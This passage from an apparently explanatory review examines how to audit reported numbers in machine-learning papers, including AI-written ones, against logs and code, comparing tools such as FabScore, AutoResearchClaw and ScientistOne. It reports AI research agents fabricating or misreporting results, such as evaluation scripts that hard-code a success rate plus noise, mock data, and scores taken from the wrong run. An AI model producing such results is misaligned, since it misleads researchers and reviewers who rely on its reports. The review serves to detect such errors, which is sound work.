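| A free choice for each cell | 2,401 | 0.0034 |

Allowing a documented boundary makes a false match up to nine times as likely as requiring a single convention, but still about 30 times less likely than allowing a free choice for each cell. The added risk seems acceptable, since it avoids rejecting every paper with borrowed baselines.

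When authors copied a number from an earlier paper and cited that paper, the auditor doesn't need to search the log, because the only candidate value is the number printed there. If the authors forgot the citation, the bounded search will wrongly flag the table, and they can correct this by naming the source.

A documented boundary can explain the numbers without making the comparison fair. In the robot study, Xu and colleagues compared training on all the demonstrations with training on the shortest 75%, using the same three training seeds. Under their original protocol, selecting the shortest demonstrations raised the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. After they changed the checkpoint reporting, the number of test attempts and the evaluation seed together, the same selection lowered the rate from 80.5% to 79.5%.

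If a paper took 76.7% from the first protocol and 79.5% from the second, both numbers would be genuine, but the apparent gain of 2.8 points would come entirely from the change of protocol. The auditor should therefore report any case where a method and its baseline follow different protocols, even when every cell matches the logs.

### Evidence that limits help

No published study seems to have compared a bounded search with an unrestricted one on the same papers. The support for these rules comes mostly from the arithmetic above and from experience with similar problems in psychology and proteomics.

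The closest evidence comes from the three settings that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested. The strict setting is the full test described earlier. The balanced setting drops the minimum context score, and the broad setting also allows one decoy to score as high as the claim.

| Setting | Traceable claims certified | Certified claims that were traceable | False values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34% | 95% | 1.3% |
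| Balanced | 51% | 88% | 3.8% |
| Broad | 55% | 89% | 8.7% |

The first two columns of figures come from the new sample, corrected for how the researchers drew it, and the last comes from shifted copies of earlier claims. Loosening the rules recovered more genuine numbers but let through up to seven times as many false ones. Moving from the balanced rules to the broad ones more than doubled the share of false values let through, while the share of traceable claims rose by only four percentage points.

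This supports the general trade-off, but the program never calculates a mean or a gain, so the study can't show how much limiting the conventions helps. A direct test would need papers whose authors had recorded their calculations, and altered copies of those papers. Auditors would check some of these with the limit and some without it, and the researchers would count how many altered tables passed and how many honest ones failed. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how many honest machine-learning papers a limited search would flag.

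## What verdict a match or a mismatch supports

Whether or not the auditor finds a convention that reproduces the printed numbers from the log, they still have to decide what that means for the paper. A matching convention may contradict the caption, and a failed search may only mean that some runs are missing. Most cases fall into one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the paper prints | What the invented log shows |
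|---|---|---|
| Supported as described | 72.0, "mean of five seeds at the final checkpoint" | The five final scores average 72.0 |
| Supported by an unstated convention | 73.3, "mean of five seeds" | The mean is 73.3 at the checkpoints with the best test score |
| Real value, wrongly described | 73.6, "mean of five seeds at the final checkpoint" | That mean is 72.0, and seed 4 scored 73.6 |
| Undecided | 72.4, "average of seed 5's last five checkpoints" | The log has only three scores for seed 5 |
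| Contradicted by complete records | 74.0, "mean of five seeds at the final checkpoint" | That mean is 72.0, and none of the nine conventions gives 74.0 |

The verdict depends on the caption's wording. The 73.3 counts as supported only because its caption doesn't name a checkpoint. If the caption said "final checkpoint", the value would still be in the logs, but its description would be wrong. One matching cell is weak evidence for an unstated convention, since invented numbers often match some value in the logs. Unless the convention reproduces a whole table or column, "undecided" is the safer verdict.

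The log lacks the five scores that the paper describes, so an auditor can't use it to confirm or refute the claim. The 72.4 also equals seed 1's best test score, but that match isn't enough to conclude that the authors mislabelled it.

Failing to find a match contradicts the paper only if the paper describes the calculation fully, the log contains every score the calculation uses, and the auditor has some reason to think these are the runs behind the paper, such as matching dates and settings. If the authors trained ten seeds but logged only five, the reported 74.0 could still be correct.

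### Why a real value can still be an error

The 73.6 is correct only as a claim about one model. A reader who mistakes it for the mean will expect a new training run to reach about that accuracy. If scores are normally distributed around 72.0 with the log's SD of 1.26 points, only about one run in ten would reach 73.6.

The auditor knows that the description is wrong but can only infer where the number came from, because 73.6 might match seed 4 by chance. A careful report would therefore read: "The five-seed mean is 72.0. The printed 73.6 equals seed 4's final score." It would not accuse anyone of choosing the best seed.

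### Why a failed search doesn't prove invention

People and AI agents may calculate a number without saving the result, or exclude a run without saying so. Suppose seed 3's run had a hardware fault and the authors left it out. The other four seeds average 73.0 at the checkpoints chosen on validation data, a value that none of the nine conventions gives. If the paper calls this a "mean of five seeds", that description is false, but the number still comes from real runs.

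The claim that someone invented a number is about how the number arose, so it needs evidence beyond a mismatch with the logs. A script that writes the result without running the experiment would be good evidence, and an admission by the authors might be too.

### FabScore

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE* (2026), describe a system that checks AI-written papers against their code. A coding agent works in four stages:

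1. **Extraction.** The agent lists every number in the tables and the results text, and every figure, as separate claims. It leaves out captions and settings, including the number of seeds.
2. **Code reading.** It reads the paper and the repository, including any stored logs, and settles the claims for which the files are decisive.
3. **Execution.** For the remaining claims, it runs the shortest useful command. If a file is missing, it first tries to regenerate it with the authors' own code.
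4. **Verdict.** It gives each claim one of six labels. If several kinds of fabrication apply, it uses the one that comes earliest in the experiment.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers with 6,978 claims. Ninety papers came from three automated research systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS). The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author.

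| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code or results support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent couldn't decide | 28.8% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code does something other than the paper describes | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported value conflicts with the actual results | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |

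The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of claims. That share ranged by source from 0.4% for FARS to 53.6% for MLR-Agent.

"Fabrication" here means any discrepancy between the paper and the code or its results, so it covers much more than invented numbers. Among the experiment fabrications, 24.0% came from a wrong formula or metric and 3.5% from software bugs. The cases closest to invention used hard-coded or simulated values in place of part of an experiment, or mock data in place of real data. These make up about 590 claims, or 8% of the total.

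One Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, but its evaluation script started from a fixed rate of 0.85 and added random noise. Such a script can write a consistent log, so an auditor who compared only the log with the paper might have called the number "supported as described". That verdict covers only the calculation, and the auditor would still have to read the code to find out whether an experiment took place.

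Result fabrication, with 206 claims, is the category closest to log matching. In about 177 of them, the paper conflicted with a stored log or output file. Most of the rest conflicted with a rerun, and about six values were mathematically impossible.

To test the verdicts, Chen and colleagues had six AI researchers review the 144 claims that FabScore had flagged in a sample of 30 papers. Two of them examined each claim, and the reviewers confirmed 142 (98.6%). This is strong evidence that the discrepancies exist, although the reviewers could see the agent's verdict and explanation, which may have encouraged them to agree. In 18 cases, however, the agent had labelled a claim a result fabrication when the reviewers traced the problem to the experiment's code.

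The reviewers didn't search for fabrications that FabScore had missed, so its recall is unknown, but a comparison in the same study suggests it is low. The main results use Claude Code as the agent, but Chen and colleagues also tried Codex on the 30 papers. Codex flagged 337 claims, and the reviewers confirmed 270 of them. If both agents divided the papers into the same claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 of those 270, and its recall was at most 53%.

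The published prompts include no rule for deciding whether a number is a mean or a best seed, which checkpoint it comes from, whether a ± is an SD or an SE, or how much rounding to accept. They mention checkpoints only as files that the agent may need or find missing. Under the nearest rule, if the paper reports a number for one model or run and it matches another's output, the agent must call it a result fabrication. That rule would probably apply to seed 4's 73.6 presented as a mean, but the error would get the same label as a made-up number.

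Under another rule, the agent must apply the fabrication label whenever the code fits the paper but the numbers differ. The difference can be as large as a factor of 100, and there is no minimum. Suppose a paper prints 73.3 as a "mean of five seeds" and the results file contains 72.0. The prompts don't require the agent to check whether 73.3 came from the checkpoints with the best test scores before calling it a fabrication, so the verdict depends on the agent's judgement. By contrast, missing code or logs can't justify a fabrication verdict, which requires files or outputs that visibly contradict the paper.

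### A claim of 10 points and a file that says 2.2

FabScore's published cases include a paper by FARS that reports a change of "~10pp" in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that a system detects. The results file shows a change of 2.2 percentage points for the same configuration. Chen and colleagues call this a result fabrication and say that no result file in the repository supports a 10-point change for any variant tested.

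An auditor should still check whether the 10 could be a percentage calculated from the 2.2. The starting rate decides this. Assuming the rate rose, the possibilities are:

| Reading of the 10 | What the rates would have to be |
|---|---|
| Gain relative to the starting rate | Starting rate near 22% (2.2 / 22 = 10%) |
| Gain relative to the new rate | New rate near 22%, starting rate near 20% |
| Cut in missed cases | Starting rate near 78% (2.2 / 22 = 10%) |

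Because both numbers are rounded, the starting rate for the usual relative gain could be anywhere from about 20% to 24%. The published case doesn't include the two rates, so a reader can't rule these explanations out. Under any of them, the paper would still be wrong, because "pp" means percentage points, but the 10 would be a real value with the wrong unit.

Before calling the claim a contradiction, an auditor should look up:

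1. The two rates behind the 2.2. If the starting rate is 50%, for example, none of these formulas gives 10%.
2. The caption and text, for what the change compares and whether it is an average or a maximum.
3. The other cells in the column. If they agree with the file as percentage points, a different formula for one cell is unlikely.
4. The history of the results file, in case someone replaced it after writing the paper.

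If the conflict remains after these checks, the auditor should ask how the authors calculated the 10-point figure and find out whether the abstract or conclusions depend on it. The report can then state that the paper gives about 10 percentage points, the results file gives 2.2, and no stored result supports the larger number. The report doesn't need the word "fabrication", which many readers will take as an accusation of fraud.

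### How language models word a mismatch

The Agents4Science organisers published code audits that show the same difficulty with wording. Their *Code Audit Report* (2025), written by Claude Code, examines a study of whether language-model reviewers accept fabricated papers. The study's results folder contained only a link to another website. The audit calls verifying the reported acceptance rates "impossible" and recommends requesting the raw outputs and analysis scripts "before making a final determination".

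That amounts to a verdict of "undecided", and the questions for the authors are sensible, including a request for the code that computes the acceptance rates from the raw reviews. But the heading gives the submission's risk as "HIGH", which a hurried reader could take as evidence that the numbers are false.

In the same audit, Claude Code listed the code's use of models called "gpt-5", "o3" and "o4-mini" as a critical problem, describing them as non-existent. All three were available when it wrote the audit in October 2025, so it was probably relying on out-of-date knowledge. FabScore's prompts tell its agent to label a claim fabricated if it names a model that has never existed. A similar mistake could lead the agent to label an honest result fabricated.

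Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* of another submission, on investment in office buildings, gives the code a severe rating, "HIGH", and also "Agent reproducibility: True". The reasons for the "HIGH" rating include a bug in the evaluation and missing experimental outputs. A single grade does not distinguish a bug, which can make the reported numbers wrong, from missing outputs, which only prevent anyone from checking them.

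Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited claims from four AI research systems, one of them their own. They labelled each claim as supported, drifted (it conflicts with its evidence) or unverifiable. Missing records make a claim unverifiable and never count as a mismatch by themselves. The researchers checked whether cited sources support an idea, whether the code implements it and whether the experiments justify the conclusion. They also recalculated the numbers in claims, but a numerical match alone didn't establish that the result belonged to the right method.

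Neither this audit nor FabScore has a label for every outcome.

| Outcome | FabScore | Wang and colleagues' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Supported as described | Verified | Supported |
| Supported by an unstated convention | No separate label | No separate label |
| Real value, wrongly described | Result fabrication | Drifted |
| Undecided | No code files, or insufficient evidence | Unverifiable |
| Contradicted by complete records | Result fabrication | Drifted |

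The first pass of the audit left 198 of 706 records unverifiable. A language model with web access then looked for more evidence and found support for 135 of them, confirmed a mismatch in 35 and left 28 open. About two thirds of the unverifiable claims had support that the first pass hadn't found, which is a good reason not to treat "unverifiable" as "false".

Wang and colleagues combine drifted and unverifiable claims in their main rate. One system had a rate of 100% on a set of 16 claims, although the audit had confirmed no mismatch in any of them. They also report the two counts separately, and anyone who cites the rate should include those counts.

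Their 20 published case notes are better models for wording a verdict. Each gives the claim, the evidence and the reason for the decision, and many add what the decision doesn't establish. In one case, an agent concluded that a training technique slightly helped on one task and harmed two others. The logged errors showed the reverse on all three tasks. The agent had used real values but swapped the results with and without the technique.

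Another paper reported reductions in forecasting error of 1.06–1.75%, but the records give 1.050025% and 1.756577%. These round to 1.05–1.76%, so the auditors marked the claim as drifted. They also noted that the new method still won all 12 comparisons. Rounding the lower figure up and the higher figure down would give the printed values, which suggests a rounding mistake rather than invented numbers. If the verdict left out the size of the error, this case would sound as serious as the swapped results.

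Human reviewers checked all 20 cases, kept 14 of the automated labels and changed the other six. Five claims went from unverifiable to supported after the reviewers recovered missing run records. In one of these, an agent had reported a 97.4860% reduction in error. The rounded errors in the summary give 97.4861%, but the original values give the reported figure. The sixth claim had been labeled a mismatch, and the reviewers removed that label after reading a sentence about earlier work less literally.

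### What happens when people recompute results

Psychologists have measured how often further inquiry resolves a mismatch. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, recomputed 1,324 values from 35 articles in *Cognition*, a journal that requires authors to share their data. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) did the same for 25 articles in *Psychological Science*. Both studies counted an article as failing if any value was off by at least 10% or if the description was too vague to follow. *The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research* covers 46 articles from three American Psychological Association journals and counts claims rather than articles.

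| Articles | Failed as described | Later resolved | What resolved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 in *Cognition* | 24 articles | 11 articles | Authors' help |
| 25 in *Psychological Science* | 16 articles | 6 articles | Authors' help |
| 46 in APA journals | 87 of 232 claims | 18 claims | A different analysis |

Authors' help resolved 17 of the 40 failing articles in the first two rows (43%). A different analysis resolved 21% of the failing claims in the last row. The two rates aren't directly comparable because one bad value is enough to fail an article.

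In the *Cognition* study, the researchers identified 57 problems. Thirty were incomplete or ambiguous descriptions of the analysis, such as an unreported averaging step or an unusual formula for the standard error. Ten were problems in the data files, five were typing errors and three were mistakes in the original analysis. The researchers could not identify a cause for the other nine, even after writing to the original authors. The authors helped resolve 33 of the 57, and in 24 of those they only had to explain what they had done.

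After that, 64 values (5%) were still off by at least 10%. Of these, 17 were standard deviations or standard errors, and only four were means or medians. Hardwicke and colleagues note that some of these values may be correct even though nobody can reconstruct the calculation. When one value failed to reproduce but the values around it did, a typing error seemed the most likely cause.

A 10% tolerance would be far too loose for machine-learning accuracies. Another 146 values in the *Cognition* study were off by less than 10%, so about 16% of all the values differed by some amount. The articles in both of Hardwicke and colleagues' studies came with usable data, so the results are probably better than they would be for psychology as a whole.

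Most of the errors seem to have been harmless. Neither the *Cognition* study nor the later one found clear signs that the errors undermined an article's conclusions. In the APA journals, however, 13 of the 185 claims reported as statistically significant were no longer significant after the recalculation.

### When to ask the authors

If machine-learning papers are at all like the articles in the *Cognition* study, an auditor who publishes a verdict of "contradicted" without contacting the authors will often be wrong. It still makes sense to finish the bounded search before contacting them. In the *Cognition* study, at least two people worked on each article before anyone wrote to the authors. They tried a few obvious alternatives, such as another version of a t-test, but otherwise recorded that the article gave too little information. Hardwicke and colleagues wanted to avoid guesswork that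 could go on indefinitely and might reveal more about the checker's detective skills than about the article.

The auditor should ask an open question, such as "How did you calculate the 73.3?" Asking "Did you use the checkpoint with the best test score?" gives the authors an explanation that already fits. Even with an open question, the authors are proposing a convention after everyone has seen the numbers, so the auditor should test it on other cells or ask for the script and the score of each seed. This matters even more if the author is an AI agent, which may produce a plausible account of a calculation it has no record of.

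In the *Psychological Science* study, no author responded for three of the 16 failing articles. In the *Cognition* study, checks that needed the authors' help usually took between a few weeks and several months, with 5 to 25 hours of work. An auditor should therefore set a deadline for replies. If no reply arrives by then, the verdict is "contradicted" when the records are complete, with a note that the authors didn't respond, and "undecided" when the records are incomplete.

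## Recording the calculation when the paper is written

In the *Cognition* study, authors resolved many of the mismatches just by explaining what they had done. If they had saved each calculation with its result, nobody would have needed to ask. With the calculation recorded, an auditor of the invented log would have one candidate value to check instead of seven. A made-up accuracy between 72.0 and 74.8 would then match about 3% of the time (1/29) instead of 24%.

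Several recent systems save some link between a printed number and the experiment that produced it. A good test of each system is whether it catches seed 4's final score, 73.6, reported as a five-seed mean, because the value is real but mislabeled. skills.sh's *Paper Claim Audit*, a set of instructions for AI agents that check papers, lists "Reporting best seed instead of average" among the errors to catch.

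### A registry of allowed values

The registry of logged values in *AutoResearchClaw* is part of a longer chain of safeguards:

1. Before an experiment runs, a program checks the generated code for metric values that an agent has written in by hand.
2. The experiment runs without network access, so it can't download ready-made results. It reports its scores through an evaluation module that the generated code can't change.
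3. The system fills results tables from the registry and gives them to the writing agent.
4. A program checks the draft against the registry. An unmatched number in the main sections gets the draft rejected, and elsewhere the program replaces it with a visible placeholder.

Suppose the invented experiment reports only final scores. The registry would hold the method's mean of 72.0, its SD and its five single-seed scores. Of the 29 one-decimal numbers from 72.0 to 74.8, only 72.0, 72.8 and 73.6 would match a registry entry (10%). Fewer numbers match than under the nine calculations because the choice of checkpoint is already fixed. A table filled from the registry would also show the correct mean.

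The check would probably still accept 73.6 as a mean, though, because the paper mentions matching by condition but not by statistic. The code is public, so anyone could test this by putting "averages 73.6% over five seeds" into a draft and running the check. The fix looks simple in principle, since the registry already distinguishes means from single-seed values, but the program would have to work out which of them a sentence reports.

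The developers tested the registry by having the system write papers on ten topics with and without it, keeping the best of three attempts per topic. The system produced three acceptable papers with the registry and five without it, but three of the five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The developers call these values fabricated, though some could be honest calculations that nobody saved. Ten topics are too few to estimate how often such values appear.

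A value that matches the registry can also be useless. One paper compared eight cross-validation methods and reported zero bias for all of them. The paper passed the check because the zeros were in the registry, but the experiment had failed and gave the same output for every method.

### Links to log lines and a separate rerun

The system in *ScientistOne* starts with a set of notes. Each factual claim in the notes has a tag pointing to a log line, a score file, a citation or an ablation result. A program checks that each target exists and that the main score equals the best run's score. The system then writes the paper from these notes, and a second program compares each number with its log line.

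This check accepts differences of up to 5%, and 627 of 639 numbers passed it. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", which was compared with an unrelated line. The researchers found only two to four real mismatches.

The high pass rate is almost no evidence about reporting conventions, because a 5% window around 72.0 contains all seven candidate values. The window excludes the baseline, whose best seed scored 65.2, so the check could catch a method's score swapped with its rival's. But 73.6 reported as a mean would pass whether its tag pointed to seed 4's score or to a line with the true mean.

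*ScientistOne* also describes a separate audit that reruns the submitted code. A language model extracts the main score from the paper, and the auditors run the official evaluator five times. The paper passes if its score differs from the rerun by no more than

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the mean of the rerun scores and σ is their SD. The next table applies both checks to a true value of 72.0. The second row assumes that each rerun retrains the method with a new seed and that the scores vary as much as in the log.

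| Check | Accepted range | Candidate values accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Log line, 5% | 68.4 to 75.6 | 7 of 7 |
| Rerun, new seeds | 68.2 to 75.8 | 7 of 7 |
| Rerun, identical scores each time | 71.3 to 72.7 | 3 of 7 |
| Printed precision | 71.95 to 72.05 | 1 of 7 |

A rerun can still catch errors that a search of the logs would miss. ScientistOne's own papers passed in all 12 cases, and those of four other systems passed in 5 to 11 of 12. Sakana AI's AI Scientist v2 failed seven times. In four of those cases, the writing model took its score from an ablation run instead of the run whose code it submitted. One paper reported 25.39, which a search of the logs would have found, but the submitted code scored 22.79.

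A number can fail the rerun without having been invented. AutoResearchClaw also passed only 5 of 12, and the auditors traced its failures to missing helper files, a modified evaluator and random variation of 2–3%.

Two features of ScientistOne would cause problems for the invented experiment. It requires the main score to equal the best run's score, which is reasonable when a solution scores about the same every time, but for a trained model would make reporting the best seed's score the default. It also deletes the tags from the finished paper, so a reader would need the tagged notes to follow the links. Google, which built the system, now calls it the Science One Framework. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes it as an experimental prototype that keeps the raw evaluator outputs in a read-only record.

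### Numbers generated from run records

An author can avoid the matching problem by generating the reported results from run records instead of typing them. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (Youssef, 2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, does this. Each measured value in its source text is a macro, a named placeholder that the typesetting software replaces with a number. A script generates the macros from records of the runs. Each record holds the code version, the seed, the time, the output location, and hashes of the settings, input data and software environment. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes. A separate ledger links every sentence of the abstract and introduction to the run that supports it.

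The software does not produce the paper if it finds a number that looks like a measurement but has no recorded value. It also stops if two runs give different values for the same macro, or if a derived quantity does not match the values printed beside it. Authors can still type numbers quoted from other papers and constants such as the share of data used for training.

With this design, the software copies the recorded value, so the invented paper couldn't report 73.3 where the record has 72.0, and there is no tolerance to set. But the script could take the highest of the five scores while the text next to the macro says "mean". The paper would still compile, because the checks don't cover the wording. A reader who opened the script would see the mistake, which is clearly better than guessing from the log.

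Youssef describes one such check that failed. It reported that every number in the manuscript traced to a run record, but it had read only the file it had generated from those records. Youssef advises asking which files a check actually reads.

The paper's earlier versions were also wrong despite having correct numbers, because they described a scoring rule that the code didn't implement. The current version includes some of the same measurements with a different interpretation. As Youssef puts it, the records establish only that a number came from a recorded execution on recorded inputs.

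### Records that the author can't edit

All three designs depend on the honesty of whoever controls the files. Keita and Homan have built a tool, K-Veritas, to create the signed records they propose. The author types "kveritas run" before the usual command. The tool saves what the program prints, extracts the metrics, hashes the source files and measures processor and memory use every second. It sends one hash of the whole session to an outside service, which signs it with a key the author never holds. Changing a single character of the saved output would invalidate the signature.

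The run count is the most useful feature for questions about seeds. The service registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and the signed report gives the number started and the number kept. If an author trained ten seeds under K-Veritas and reported five, there would be a record of all ten, which an ordinary log may not provide, but runs made outside the tool would not be recorded.

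One public record of a small language model's training gives the validation loss at step 14,000 (1.1907), the seed, and the number of runs (one, with no failures). This is enough to check a claim about one run at one checkpoint, but a reader checking a claim about a mean would still have to calculate it.

K-Veritas can wrap any command, so the author could run the averaging script under it too. The signed output would then include "72.0 ± 1.3" and a hash of the script. Such a script finishes too quickly for the processor measurements to mean much, but the signature would still link the printed result to the code. Keita and Homan show this problem with short runs in a public record of a 1.8-second evaluation, for which the tool reported that there was too little data to judge.

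Keita and Homan concede that an attacker who controls the operating system can feed the tool false measurements, and that anyone who steals the signing key could certify anything. A script can also do heavy computation and then print numbers its author chose, although Keita and Homan argue that faking results this way takes most of the work of real research.

### Criteria for auditable agents

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose measuring how easy it is to check a report by an AI research agent. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less effort than the agent needed to produce them. The reviewers may use only the report, its sources and a structured record of how the sources support the claims. If they have to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent is not auditable. By that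 standard, even an honest paper fails if readers have to search the log to work out which reporting convention it used.

They define four measures, which the last column applies to the invented paper.

| Measure | Definition | What would lower the result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to a source | A mean with no link to its five scores |
| Provenance soundness | Share of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim | 73.6, "mean of five seeds", linked to seed 4 |
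| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports | Two results files that give 72.0 and 73.3 for one cell, with no comment |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check one claim (lower is better) | A 72.6 that the expert has to trace by trial and error |

Soundness is the only one of the four that directly tests for a best seed presented as a mean. But the formula is applied to each source separately, and none of the five final scores alone implies a mean of 72.0, so a correct mean linked to all five could get a soundness of zero. Linking the claim to one saved record of the calculation would avoid this.

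The proposal grew out of literature reports, where a source is usually a passage of text. It includes a worked example but no audit of real systems. Rasheed and colleagues also argue that logs alone are not enough, because they show what an agent did but not how the evidence supports a conclusion.

### A minimal record for one number

Existing tools tend to record where a value is stored but not how it was calculated. For each claim, the software package SciTeX stores the value, its place in the paper, the source file, a hash of that file and the session that produced it. To verify a claim, SciTeX checks that the source file exists and that its hash still matches. None of those fields gives the checkpoint rule, the seed rule or the measure of spread.

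Seven fields would be enough for most numbers. Here they are for "72.0 ± 1.3", the method's test accuracy in percent.

| Field | Entry | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Source runs | Seeds 1 to 5, the only runs started with these settings; log file and its hash | Dropped or unreported runs |
| Checkpoint rule | Last checkpoint of each run, scored on test data | The means at the other checkpoints, 72.6 and 73.3 |
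| Seed rule | Mean of all five scores | The median and seed 5's score, which are also 72.0 |
| Spread and n | Sample SD over training seeds, n = 5 | An SE, an interval, or variation between test questions |
| Improvement formula | None, because this is a score | A gain mistaken for a score |
| Rounding | From 72.000 and 1.265 to one decimal, after all calculations | Truncation, or arithmetic on rounded values |
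| Code | Script, version, options and software environment | A later script that gives a different result |

For the lead of 8.0, the improvement field would contain "method's mean minus baseline's mean, in percentage points", and the record would list the baseline's runs and checkpoint rule as well. A program could then repeat the calculation without choosing anything. ARATest's typed declarations serve a similar purpose for claims that compare table cells, but people usually write them after the paper is finished.

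The code field matters because some choices are too obscure for anyone to think of listing. Youssef found that ECOD, a common outlier detector, scored 0.758205 or 0.755142 on the same 240,000 network records with the same fitted model, depending on which other records the program processed at the same time. Listing only seeds and checkpoints would not have explained the difference.

### What it costs

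Recording the calculation for a new experiment should take little work, because the script that calculates the mean already has most of the information and can save it when it prints the number. One record can cover a whole column if only the list of runs changes from cell to cell. Checking results without such records is slow. The psychologists who tried to reproduce 25 articles needed a median of seven hours for each. Old projects are harder to record, because authors may no longer know which script they ran. For a baseline copied from another paper, authors can only cite that paper in the record.

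Authors should save the individual scores too. Youssef could not give error bars for several results because nobody had kept the scores of the individual network records.

Numbers that people type by hand need records as much as numbers from experiments do. *AutoResearchClaw* reports 6 and 23 human interventions for two modes in a table, but 19 and 29 in the text. These may be counts of different things, and a one-line record for each number would show whether they are.

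A more serious objection is that a record can be complete even when the author chose a flattering number. An author could report 74.8 and fill in every field truthfully, stating that the result came from the best of five seeds at the checkpoint with the best test score. The number would match the logs exactly but overstate the method's average final accuracy by 2.8 points.

In *AutoResearchClaw*, the papers the system produced in a single run per topic without human help had an average quality score of 4.03 out of 10. In the test of the registry, the same system scored 5.62 on the same ten topics, because the developers kept the best of three attempts. They state this clearly and warn readers not to compare the two figures. Some of the gap may also arise because the first average covers only the eight topics with a valid paper. Quoting the 5.62 alone would give too good an impression of a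 typical run, even though the number is fully documented.

The choice can also lie outside the seven fields. Youssef compared two attack detectors on data in time order, using the last 15% as the test set, and ECOD did better. Across the original boundary and six others, ECOD led at only three, including the original. Youssef did not pick the boundary to favour ECOD, but a record of the original comparison could not have shown that.

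A record therefore shows which convention the authors chose, but not why. A plan dated before they saw the results would help, because it shows which convention they intended to use. Keita and Homan likewise regard registering a plan in advance as a complement to signed records. Authors who didn't plan ahead can still have the script print the results of the other standard conventions in an appendix, which takes almost no extra work once the script has all the scores. A paper that reported 74.8 would then also include the mean of 72.0.
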